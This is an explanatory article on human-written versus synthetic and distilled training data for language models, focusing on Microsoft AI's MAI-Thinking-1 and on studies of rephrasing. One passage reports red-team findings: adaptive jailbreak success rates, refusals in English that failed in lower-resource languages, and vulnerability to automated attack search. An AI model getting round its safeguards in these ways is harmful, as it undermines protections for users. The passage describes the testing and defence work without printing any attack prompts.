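# Human-only versus AI-generated training data: effects on model robustness and steerability

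## Human, synthetic and distilled training data

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. People used to write nearly all of that text, but language models now write a growing part of it, and developers disagree about the consequences. Some hold that a model trained on human writing, with no text or reasoning copied from other models, behaves more predictably and is easier to steer. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, which announces a reasoning model built on this principle, uses the slogan "learned, not inherited". Others hold that AI-generated data makes training cheaper and is one of the best tools for shaping a model's behaviour. Nathan Lambert goes further in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from his course on the later stages of training, claiming that leading models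 need such data to reach the frontier.

Human-only data is training text that people wrote, with language model output excluded. AI-generated data, or synthetic data, is training text that a language model wrote wholly or partly. This broad definition covers both a teacher's textbook question that a model reworded and an encyclopedia that a model invented from scratch.

### Where AI output enters training

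In pretraining, the first stage of training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, according to the model's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

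AI output can serve as documents for a model to learn from. *It's All Training* (2026) uses a corpus, SYNTH, made entirely of text that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and replaces pretraining and the later stages with a single stage of training on it. The resulting models are small, the largest having 13 billion parameters, so the method remains unproven at the size of a frontier system. A developer can instead use AI only as a filter. Microsoft AI lets a language model keep or remove passages of a web page but not add any. The remaining sentences are all human-written, though the filter still affects which ones the new model learns from.

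The next stage is mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and the final stages that mixes specialised data, such as code, mathematics or worked instructions, with general data. It is shorter than pretraining and longer than the stages that follow. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers also use it to change the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and to train the model on longer inputs. Good specialised text is scarce, so mid-training is a natural place to use synthetic data. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), most of the domain-specific, high-quality data in the mid-training of OLMo 2, an open model, was synthetic.

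After these two stages, a model can continue a text but has not yet been trained to behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning does this with example responses, which the model learns to copy token by token. Lambert judges that synthetic data "has largely won" here because strong models write better answers at scale than most people do. Among the datasets he lists, Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a reasoning dataset, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. That is roughly 190 tokens per prompt in Alpaca and over 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3. Much of what student models now learn to copy is another model's reasoning, and the final answer is a small part of the text.

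In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Under GRPO, a common method, the model answers the same prompt many times, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. Training pushes up the answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest. The score may come from a program that runs the model's code or checks a number, in which case no AI judgement enters. It may also come from a reward model, which developers train to predict preferences, or from a language model that acts as judge. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, and one AI judgement less than a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb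 from practitioners: human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, and AI judgements are consistent but repeat the same bias throughout the data. AI can supply the problems too, by writing new ones or by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one.

Reinforcement learning also makes strictly "human-only" training impossible, because the model trains on its own output at this stage. Developers who object to AI-generated data do not usually object to this. They reject text from another developer's model, or synthetic text in the early stages of training, and these are separate commitments.

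### Four kinds of AI-generated text

In free generation, a model writes from a short instruction or a handful of seed examples. The facts, style and mistakes all come from the generating model, so developers rarely use the output as is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a loop in which filtering and scoring follow generation. Rephrasing stays closer to human writing because the model rewrites an existing document, for example as a clean encyclopedia entry or as questions and answers. If the rewriting goes well, it changes the wording but keeps the human author's content. SYNTH falls between the two methods because it starts from human articles and expands on them.

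Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In third-party distillation, another developer built the teacher, and the student may pick up that developer's choices about tone, refusals and reasoning style as well as the teacher's skills. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier or specialised version of the student. Microsoft AI rules out third-party distillation but uses self-distillation. It fine-tunes on reasoning traces from its model's own earlier runs, partly to recover after a training run collapses. Lambert describes a newer variant in which the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher receives a hint that the student does not.

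These categories overlap, because free generation and rephrasing differ in what the generating model starts from, while the two kinds of distillation differ in who built that model. A company that pays to have a rival's model rewrite web pages is both rephrasing and, in the loose current sense of the word, distilling from a third party. A company that promises "no distillation from other labs" can still train on a great deal of synthetic data from its own models.

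### The distillation loss

The word "distillation" once had a narrower meaning, and the mathematics still describes that meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match all the probabilities that a large one assigns, including those for wrong answers. The large network might give an image of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and such ratios show how it generalises. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the small network's training set. After they raised a single bias term, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although they chose the size of that correction on the test set, which inflates the figure slightly. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had apparently conveyed what a 3 looks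 like.

In a language model the same idea applies at every token. Write $q(v)$ for the probability that the teacher gives token $v$ and $p(v)$ for the student's. The usual measure of their disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{v} q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "She drank a cup of" and the vocabulary has three tokens: *tea*, *coffee* and *milk*. The teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

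$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.392-0.139-0.069=0.184.$$

The student turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.3 for *tea*, +0.2 for *coffee* and +0.1 for *milk*. One training step therefore raises the logit for *tea* and lowers the other two, each in proportion to its error.

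When the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, the target is a single token sampled from the teacher instead of the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the loss is $-\ln p$ of that token. If the token is *tea*, the slopes are −0.6, +0.4 and +0.2. If it is *milk*, which happens one time in ten, they are +0.4, +0.4 and −0.8, so this step pushes *tea* down. The average over the teacher's draws is again −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. This is why *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) treats minimising this divergence as equivalent to ordinary supervised learning on the teacher's samples. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show algebraically that the loss on teacher text equals, on average, the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change.

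So the two methods have the same target, though sampled text is a noisier way to reach it. This is true only if the samples follow the teacher's real distribution. Kim and Rush, who introduced training on teacher text in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), searched for the teacher's most probable output instead of sampling. In the toy example that output is always *tea*, so the student's probability for *tea* drifts towards 1, which is higher than the teacher's.

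The order of the two distributions in the formula also matters. A second student with probabilities 0.8, 0.199 and 0.001 gives *milk* almost no probability. Its forward KL, the direction used above, is 0.368, twice that of the first student. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the reverse KL, which is 0.101 for the second student and 0.192 for the first. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for dropping something the teacher occasionally produces, whereas reverse KL mostly penalises it for producing what the teacher would not.

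Reverse KL is commonly used with on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The student writes the text because a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no guidance after its own mistakes. In the classical analysis of imitation learning, a student with error rate $\epsilon$ per step can accumulate a loss of order $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps, and corrections along its own path can reduce this to order $\epsilon L$. Lambert calls this more of an analogy than a theorem for language models, and a controlled test supports his caution. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, varying which model wrote the text separately from the direction of the KL. The best average accuracy over three reasoning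 tasks was 72% on student text and 73% on teacher text. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

Which distillation methods a developer can use depends on their access to the teacher model. Matching its full distributions requires its logits, which many closed models do not expose, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. Token-by-token matching also normally requires a shared vocabulary. *SODA* (2026) uses the term "black-box" for the setting in which a developer can query a commercial model but gets only text back. Within one company, the obstacle is storing the logits, so *Let the Data Decide* (2026) saves only the teacher's top few at each position. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes small models that learned from a teacher's probabilities instead of plain next-token prediction. Third-party distillation from a closed model, by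 contrast, nearly always means training on sampled text, so experiments with full distributions are only indirect evidence about it.

### Senses of robustness and steerability

Both sides of the dispute promise models that are robust and steerable, but both terms are hard to pin down. Robustness is how well wanted behaviour holds up under some kind of pressure. One kind is an unfamiliar input, such as a harder problem or a topic missing from the training data. Another is an attack, in which a person searches for a prompt that gets round the model's safety training. A good average on unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence that a model will resist attack, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A third kind is further training, which can cause a model to lose old abilities. Piskorz and colleagues measured that loss on seven benchmarks outside the training task. Average scores moved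 by at most 1.3 percentage points at a low learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points when the rate was five times higher, with only modest differences between teacher-written and student-written text.

Steerability is how reliably people can change a model's behaviour on purpose. Most users do this with instructions. Developers also use further training, and the data the model was trained on earlier affects the result. Liu and colleagues found that mixing 20% code into mid-training cut a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888 after identical fine-tuning, while a mathematics mix made no difference. The least familiar method edits activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. An engineer adds a vector to the state that passes from layer to layer, which shifts the output in a chosen direction without changing the weights. *Correcting or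 Continuing?* (2026) uses distillation to train such vectors on a frozen model.

A result about one sense of robustness or steerability does not carry over to another, and sometimes two senses conflict. If a refusal survives fine-tuning, a safety team would call it robust, but a customer who wants to remove it would call the model hard to steer. In a milder case, Piskorz and colleagues found that student models trained on their own text did better on harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably last through subsequent reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI's case for human data also shifts between senses. Its technical report links steerability and robustness to long runs of reinforcement learning, while its announcement links steerability to coping with new situations. Evidence for either would not show whether the model follows instructions better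 or resists jailbreaks.

The phrase "trained without AI data" needs the same care, because it can be true of one cell in the table below and false of the cell next to it.

| Stage | AI output to copy | AI-written prompts or tasks | AI scores | AI as filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Generated or rephrased documents; teacher probabilities | Questions inside synthetic documents | Rare as a direct training signal | Keeps or removes human text |
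| Mid-training | Synthetic mathematics, code and instructions | Question-and-answer sets | Rare as a direct training signal | Selects a higher-quality subset |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers and reasoning traces from a teacher or an earlier version | New prompts from seed examples | Ranks candidate answers before training | Drops faulty examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Teacher probabilities on the student's attempts, in on-policy distillation | New or reworded problems | AI judge or reward model | Drops problems with suspect answers |

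## The case for human data: Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI, which builds Microsoft's own models, released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. The model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token (here about 35 billion of nearly 1 trillion). Microsoft AI also released a long technical report, so readers can compare the company's principle with what it did.

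### The argument against imitation

In its June announcement, Microsoft AI concedes that imitation is the quicker way to acquire a skill, but argues that an imitator stays "fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher" and adapts badly to new situations. The company does not spell out the mechanism, but a plausible one is that the student copies the teacher's behaviour without receiving the feedback that shaped it. Suppose another developer trained a teacher to refuse certain questions about medicines. A student that copies the teacher's answers learns the refusals along with the pharmacology, but nothing in its training marks where the rule should stop. Its behaviour is therefore hard to predict on questions unlike any in the copied text.

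This reasoning applies to any teacher, including one from the same company. An in-house teacher differs only in that the developer made its design choices and can revise them.

In the technical report, Microsoft AI also makes an argument about reinforcement learning, which it calls a "climb". It wants to keep improving a model over thousands of training steps, and it holds that abilities learned by imitation are too brittle to support this. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model sometimes produces, so a model that has copied one style of answer too closely has fewer alternatives to try. Microsoft AI warns of this effect when it discusses copying too many of its own model's reasoning traces. The warning therefore concerns the amount of copying and leaves open whether copying a different model is worse.

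Microsoft also argues in its announcement that a developer who cannot account for the data that shaped a model can neither fully understand the model's behaviour nor credibly improve it. Text from a rival's closed model is hard to account for in this way because a developer using it cannot inspect the data behind it. Traceable data mainly benefits Microsoft, however, because the company withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. Customers therefore have to trust that the data is traceable.

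The company's description of the data also seems to have changed soon after the launch. Two press accounts, Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) and Republic World's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describe it as "commercially licensed". By 8 June the announcement used "traceable" and "enterprise-grade" instead. The later wording better fits the technical report, which describes a mixture of licensed and publicly available material. Free Press Journal also gives the number of human comparisons as 1,350, while the updated page gives 1,276. Microsoft AI updated the announcement again on 12 August, when it opened the model to the public as a preview. It did not change the wording of the case against imitation, but added a claim of state-of-the-art performance in mathematics, knowledge and coding for the model's "weight class".

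Microsoft AI also wants independence, with control over everything from its chips to its reinforcement learning software. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) gives this commercial motive in its headline, and notes that Microsoft has been OpenAI's biggest backer and a major partner of Anthropic. Independence is a good business reason to avoid a rival's outputs, but it would apply equally even if distilled models behaved perfectly.

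Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information as well as news, objects to distillation for a different reason. In *Thomson*, the company's report on a model of the same name, Chen, Parker and colleagues argue that large-scale distillation assumes a stronger teacher exists and that the student typically cannot surpass it. A developer that wants to lead therefore cannot rely on distillation. This argument concerns limits on ability and has no implications for steerability.

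The Thomson project is also awkward support for Microsoft's case, because it takes far more than text from other models. Chen and colleagues started from the finished weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, and they acknowledge that they had no control over the data used to train them. They also used other open models as judges and rephrased documents for mid-training. With at most 368 graphics processors, compared with 8,192 for Microsoft's pretraining run, they raised the larger model's average score on their own tests from 73.0 to 78.5.

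They also changed its behaviour a great deal. The score on their test of political neutrality rose from 51.5 for the Qwen model to 97.3 for Thomson after training against a written set of principles, which suggests that inherited ability can be steered. The score in the category they call robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3, possibly because of this change. These are the developer's own measurements, and neutrality was a trait it had set out to change, so they do not show that every inherited trait is so easy to alter.

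### Training on human text and the model's own attempts

Microsoft AI took its pretraining data from web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code on GitHub. It used no open training datasets and added no text written by a language model. It also tried to remove AI-written text from what it collected, which mattered because the web pages run up to September 2025 and the books and journals up to March 2026. It excluded huggingface.co, a site where developers share models and datasets, mainly to keep leaked benchmark questions out of training, but this presumably kept out many synthetic datasets too.

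Code made up 54.6% of the 30 trillion tokens of human data used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. Science and engineering made up 15.8%, general web text 14.9%, and mathematics 5.4%. Because good mathematics is scarce, the model trained on the mathematics data more than five times on average, but on only about half of the available web text.

Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens, all from the same corpus. OLMo 2's mid-training mix included synthetic text, but Microsoft AI added none at this stage and filtered for better human documents instead. For reasoning, it kept technically sound texts that analyse a problem and dropped those that only state facts. The resulting mix was 55% code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% everything else.

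Reinforcement learning then started from a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, that had not been trained on reasoning traces. A common shortcut is to train a model to copy worked reasoning before this stage. Microsoft AI instead gave its model only a short prompt to reason first and then answer, with tags to separate the two parts. The model attempted each suitable problem 128 times. Microsoft AI kept the problems it solved between 10% and 80% of the time, because a model trained with GRPO learns little from a problem when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The maximum length of an attempt rose in steps from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

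Most of the tasks came from people. For science and mathematics, the company extracted more than 5 million problems with known answers from textbooks, academic papers, forums and competitions. For programming, it started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and looked for those where a programmer had fixed a reported bug and supplied tests for the fix. After several rounds of checks, 265,617 working tasks remained. A program grades solutions to these tasks by running the tests.

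Microsoft AI used a reward model to grade qualities that no program can check, such as tone and general helpfulness. The company built the reward model from its own base model and trained it only on the preferences of human annotators, who scored competing answers from 1 to 5.

### AI output in the recipe

After pretraining, the company used AI output freely, mostly to write questions and grade answers. It did so even to train steerability, the quality that the announcement says imitators lack. To teach the model to follow instructions, Microsoft AI combined prompts from human experts with synthetic ones. A language model wrote instructions based on a hand-made list of constraint types, placed them in conversations across more than 40 domains, and wrote rubrics for grading the replies. Some conversations include deliberate conflicts between the platform's owner, the developer and the user,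 so that training can reward the model for obeying the right one. The company found that the experts' prompts helped the model begin learning to follow instructions, while the synthetic prompts gave the widest coverage.

Language models also built more than 150 practice environments for tool use, with 130,000 tasks. Given a plain-English description of a service such as travel booking, they wrote the tools, filled a database with invented entries and composed the users' requests. Language models often rewrote the problems from human textbooks too. Programs cannot easily check proofs, and a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, so Microsoft AI had a language model turn both into open questions. About 44% of the science and mathematics problems began in one of these two formats, and only a small fraction of the multiple-choice ones stayed as they were.

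AI judges did much of the grading. Microsoft AI calls AI feedback "a fast lever to shape the behavior of the model" because developers can change a judge's instructions without collecting new human preferences. Developers who favour AI-generated data make the same argument.

Microsoft AI did not rely on human preferences alone for safety training. In one audit, the reward model gave at least 3 points out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the safety policy. The company therefore let an AI safety judge override the reward model, so that a response judged to break the policy gets the lowest reward no matter how much people might like it.

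When one language model writes a question and another grades the reply, the model in training still has to find the answer itself, so it isn't imitating in the strict sense. Microsoft AI can fairly say that such a model learned its abilities, although the grading model's preferences can still influence it through the grades.

The consolidation stage is harder to reconcile with the slogan. Microsoft AI trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, one for science and competitive programming, one for software and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train a single model to copy their outputs, followed by a light round of reinforcement learning. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore a distilled model, with three teachers trained from the same base. Science and coding traces made up 89% of the tokens it was trained to copy.

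Microsoft gave a plainer account in August, when it placed the model on the European market. According to its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), models generated all the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. This seems slightly inconsistent with another entry in the document, which mentions internal models that added reasoning to human-written responses. Microsoft lists its own earlier checkpoints as teachers for mathematics, science and software, and a separate safety-tuned model for safety reasoning. It says it used synthetic data because human annotation alone could not supply enough. Because the document covers data collected up to July, it may describe a slightly later version of the model than the June report does.

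Microsoft also writes there that it used no publicly available general-purpose model to create outputs for "direct training". The word "direct" leaves room for outside models in supporting roles, and Microsoft used at least one this way. In pretraining, it used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small Alibaba model that turns a document into a list of numbers, to group texts with similar meanings, and kept only a few from each group. The Qwen model wrote none of the corpus but influenced which human documents stayed in it. Microsoft also split its text into tokens with a vocabulary from OpenAI, because this suited its existing software.

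Microsoft followed two fairly narrow rules. It did not deliberately include model-written text in pretraining or mid-training, and it did not train on answers or reasoning from another developer's model. The rest of its training can't accurately be called "human-only".

### Results against other models

The benchmark results give some support to the claim of steerability, but they are mixed. The table compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, where possible, with the best score in Microsoft AI's comparison. All scores are percentages.

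| Benchmark | Subject | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Instructions a program can check | 69 | 50 | – |
| AdvancedIF | Complex instructions, graded by rubric | 85 | 86 | – |
| MultiChallenge | Instructions over a long conversation | 53 | 57 | – |
| BFCL v3 | Tool calls | 72 | 76 | – |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 (Opus 4.6) |
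| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.2 | 89.9 | 92.8 (GPT 5.4) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 52.8 | – | 58.6 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks at a command line | 46.0 | 59.1 | 75.1 (GPT 5.4) |

MAI-Thinking-1 has a large lead of 19 points on IFBench but is slightly behind on the other two tests of instruction following. If human pretraining data made a model generally easier to steer, we would expect it to lead on all three. The reward used in training is a likelier explanation, because it came from programs that check whether a reply obeys a constraint, such as a ten-word limit, and IFBench tests much the same thing. Microsoft AI cites the same paper for the benchmark and for this type of reward.

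Microsoft's human evaluation gave a similar result. Raters from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, compared answers to 1,276 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 49% of the time and Sonnet 45%, with the rest tied. The advantage came from concision and style. The difference on instruction following was −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a margin of error of 0.02. Against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of comparisons and lost 52%. Microsoft ran this evaluation with a paid partner, and in June Tech Times noted that the claim still needed neutral replication.

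The results are good evidence that the method is workable. A model that began reinforcement learning without copied reasoning reached 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. On SWE-Bench Pro it came within a point of Opus 4.6, though it ranked last among the six models with a score. Kimi K2.6 scored 5.8 points higher on that test and also did better on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Kimi K2.6's base family, Kimi-K2, is almost the same size as Microsoft's model, with 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. These results are hard to reconcile with the August claim that Microsoft's model leads its weight class in coding, unless the model has improved since June. The August page still gives the June scores for mathematics.

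Terminal-Bench comes closest to testing whether the model adapts to something new. Microsoft AI had not trained it in such command-line environments, and so presents its score of 46.0 as a sign of generalisation from other software tasks. That score was the lowest of the eight models compared. The other developers may have trained specifically for such tasks, in which case the gap reflects that training more than adaptability. Either way, the result does not support the claim that a model copes better with new situations if it was not trained on the outputs of another developer's model.

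MAI-Thinking-1 resisted jailbreaks about as well as competing models. In Microsoft AI's tests with adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker revises the prompt over several tries, 26.8% of attacks on it succeeded. The rates were 26.4% for Sonnet 4.6, 25.1% for Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for GPT-5.4, though the competitors' rates reflect any extra filters their providers apply.

Testers got earlier versions of the model to produce content in Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages that it reliably refused to produce in English. They also found it vulnerable to Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated method in which a language model keeps improving its attack prompts. Microsoft AI addressed this second weakness with synthetic data. It generated harmful scenarios, refined them with the same kind of automated search until they defeated the current model, and trained on the results. It reports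 a large drop in successful attacks.

### The missing controlled comparison

Even if MAI-Thinking-1 had beaten Sonnet 4.6 on all of these benchmarks, that would not have shown that human data was the cause. The two models also differ in architecture, compute, rewards, human annotators and probably size, any of which could affect the scores. Microsoft AI also does not establish that Sonnet learned from another developer's model, so Sonnet may not be an "imitator".

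A fair test would train two models the same way, varying only whether humans or AI wrote some of the training text. Microsoft AI's report includes no such test in its comparison of base models, internal safety evaluation, account of red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) or conclusion.

The comparison of base models comes closest of these, because it leaves out the later stages of training. It measures bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. On mathematics, MAI-Base-1, the pretrained model behind MAI-Thinking-1, scored 0.3844, Kimi-K2 scored 0.3853 and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.3788. These models still differ in architecture, size and the amount and quality of their data. The measure may also favour human training text, because most of the test material came from people whom Microsoft paid to write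 it. A model trained only on human text should be good at predicting how people write, whether or not it is better at mathematics.

Microsoft AI already has a suitable method for the missing test. To judge a change in design or data, it trains a series of models of increasing size and fits a curve to the baseline,

$$L = f(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E,$$

where $C$ is the training cost, $L$ is the loss on held-out text, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ are constants. If a candidate reaches loss $L'$ at cost $C'$, its efficiency gain is

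$$\mathrm{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'},$$

the cost at which the baseline would reach the same loss, divided by the candidate's own cost. A gain of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30% more computing. The company could take its human corpus as the baseline and replace a tenth of it with rephrased or generated text for the candidate. That would measure the effect on prediction. To measure the effect on steerability, it would then have to put both models through identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and compare how well they follow new instructions.

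Such a test would probably have to be large. In an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of training data, one heavy in code and one heavy in science, and changed nothing else. Small models trained on the science mixture predicted scientific text better. When the company trained models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens of each mixture, the science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. A small trial comparing human-written and AI-written text could mislead in the same way, in favour of either side.

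## The case for AI-generated data: cheaper pretraining

Developers who favour synthetic data point to a shortage of high-quality text, like the shortage that made Microsoft AI repeat its mathematics data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) cites several studies warning that such text is running out. Repetition is a poor substitute for new text because further passes through the same corpus, called epochs, bring diminishing returns, as *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) notes. The technical report on Moonshot AI's open model, *Kimi K2* (2025), says that one epoch is too few for a model to absorb the facts in a text, while many epochs risk overfitting, in which the model learns the exact wording at the expense of anything more general.

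A developer can get around this by having a language model restate the text. The restated version is new to the model in training and may also be easier to learn from. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that it is easier, and give an example from mathematics. A person writing up a solution may put the final answer first, having worked it out elsewhere, so pretraining requires the model to predict the answer before any of the working. A language model produces each token from the tokens before it, so its solutions tend to give the steps in an order that another model can follow. Abdin and colleagues also argue that a model trained on a fact only from web forums will give that fact a low probability in a chat, and that rewriting it as a chat answer makes it easier to use there.

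### One web page through a rephrasing pipeline

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes its prompts and some of the results. The pipeline has five steps. One example is a shop's page for an intercooler, a part that cools the air on its way into a Porsche engine. The page gives its title three times, includes stray menu text such as "More Views", and describes the part in fragments: 100% more cooling area than the stock unit, "bolts in stock location", two finishes, and a fit for every model year from 1978 to 1989.

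1. The developer takes the page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
2. A program pastes the page into a prompt. One prompt asks for a full article in the style of Wikipedia, and another asks for questions and answers that cover all the information.
3. A generator model, here a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, writes the new version. The article version drops the menu text and the repeated titles and turns the fragments into sentences.
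4. A filter removes obvious failures, which Kang and colleagues identify mainly by length. It discards outputs of fewer than 50 tokens, for example.
5. The developer shuffles the remaining documents together with human web pages and trains a model on the mixture.

The article keeps nearly all the facts, but the generator added a closing recommendation that calls the part an ideal choice for owners who want better performance. The question-and-answer version gives the stock unit's cooling area as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". It also treats the verb "bolts" as a noun and asks where the bolts go. A filter based on length doesn't catch either mistake.

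Moonshot AI rewrites text more carefully in its pipeline for Kimi K2. It uses many prompts so that the rewrites differ in style and perspective. Because models tend to lose information when they rewrite a long text all at once, it splits long documents into pieces, rewrites them in order with the earlier pieces as context, and joins the results. It then compares the meaning of each new passage with its source, a check that might have caught the mistake about the cooling area.

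### Rephrasing against repetition

Moonshot AI also tested whether training on rephrased text works better than repeating the original. It trained an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.76% after ten epochs of the original text, 27.39% after ten epochs of a single rephrased version, and 28.94% after one epoch of ten different rephrasings.

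All three runs covered the material ten times, so extra exposure does not explain the gain. About 70% of the gain came from a single rephrasing, even though the model saw that same version ten times. This suggests that clearer wording helped more than variety did, which fits the argument of Abdin and colleagues. But the test covers only factual recall. Moonshot AI also rephrased each of its other large knowledge collections at most twice, and its report lists factual accuracy, invented claims and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems in extending the method to other kinds of text.

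### Mixtures of human and synthetic text

Kang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models to find out how much synthetic text helps. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters, and each trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Training them all took over 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

The team compared three kinds of synthetic text: the article rewrites, the question-and-answer rewrites, and textbooks. To make a textbook, the generator wrote a ten-chapter outline from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, so the textbook kept little of the page beyond its topic. Each kind made up a third, two-thirds or all of the training data, and unfiltered Common Crawl pages made up the rest. The team scored the models by their loss on human-written text from 14 domains, including books, court documents and medical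 papers, and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were notably worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind web text. In about 400 more models trained to find the best proportions, the best share of article-style rewrites was about 30% at every scale. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale.

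Kang and colleagues can't fully explain why mixtures perform better. Every source they examined lacks some words that are common in the test text, so combining sources covers more of them. But Common Crawl, which had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the test text, still performed worse than the mixtures. They suspect a trade-off in which rewriting improves quality and human text supplies diversity.

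The comparison with unfiltered web pages exaggerates the advantage of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues themselves liken article-style rewriting to aggressive filtering, so a developer that filters as heavily as Microsoft AI does would already have part of the benefit.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, provide a stricter comparison. Working mainly at Hugging Face, they trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. The best filtered web corpus, DCLM, scored 13.77. Wikipedia-style rewriting, even when mixed half and half with filtered web text, scored only 13.14. Formats that reorganise the content did better:

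| New format | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of frequent questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Rephrasing also made low-quality web pages useful for training. A model trained only on the high-quality data scored 11.82, and replacing half of that data with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 12.99.

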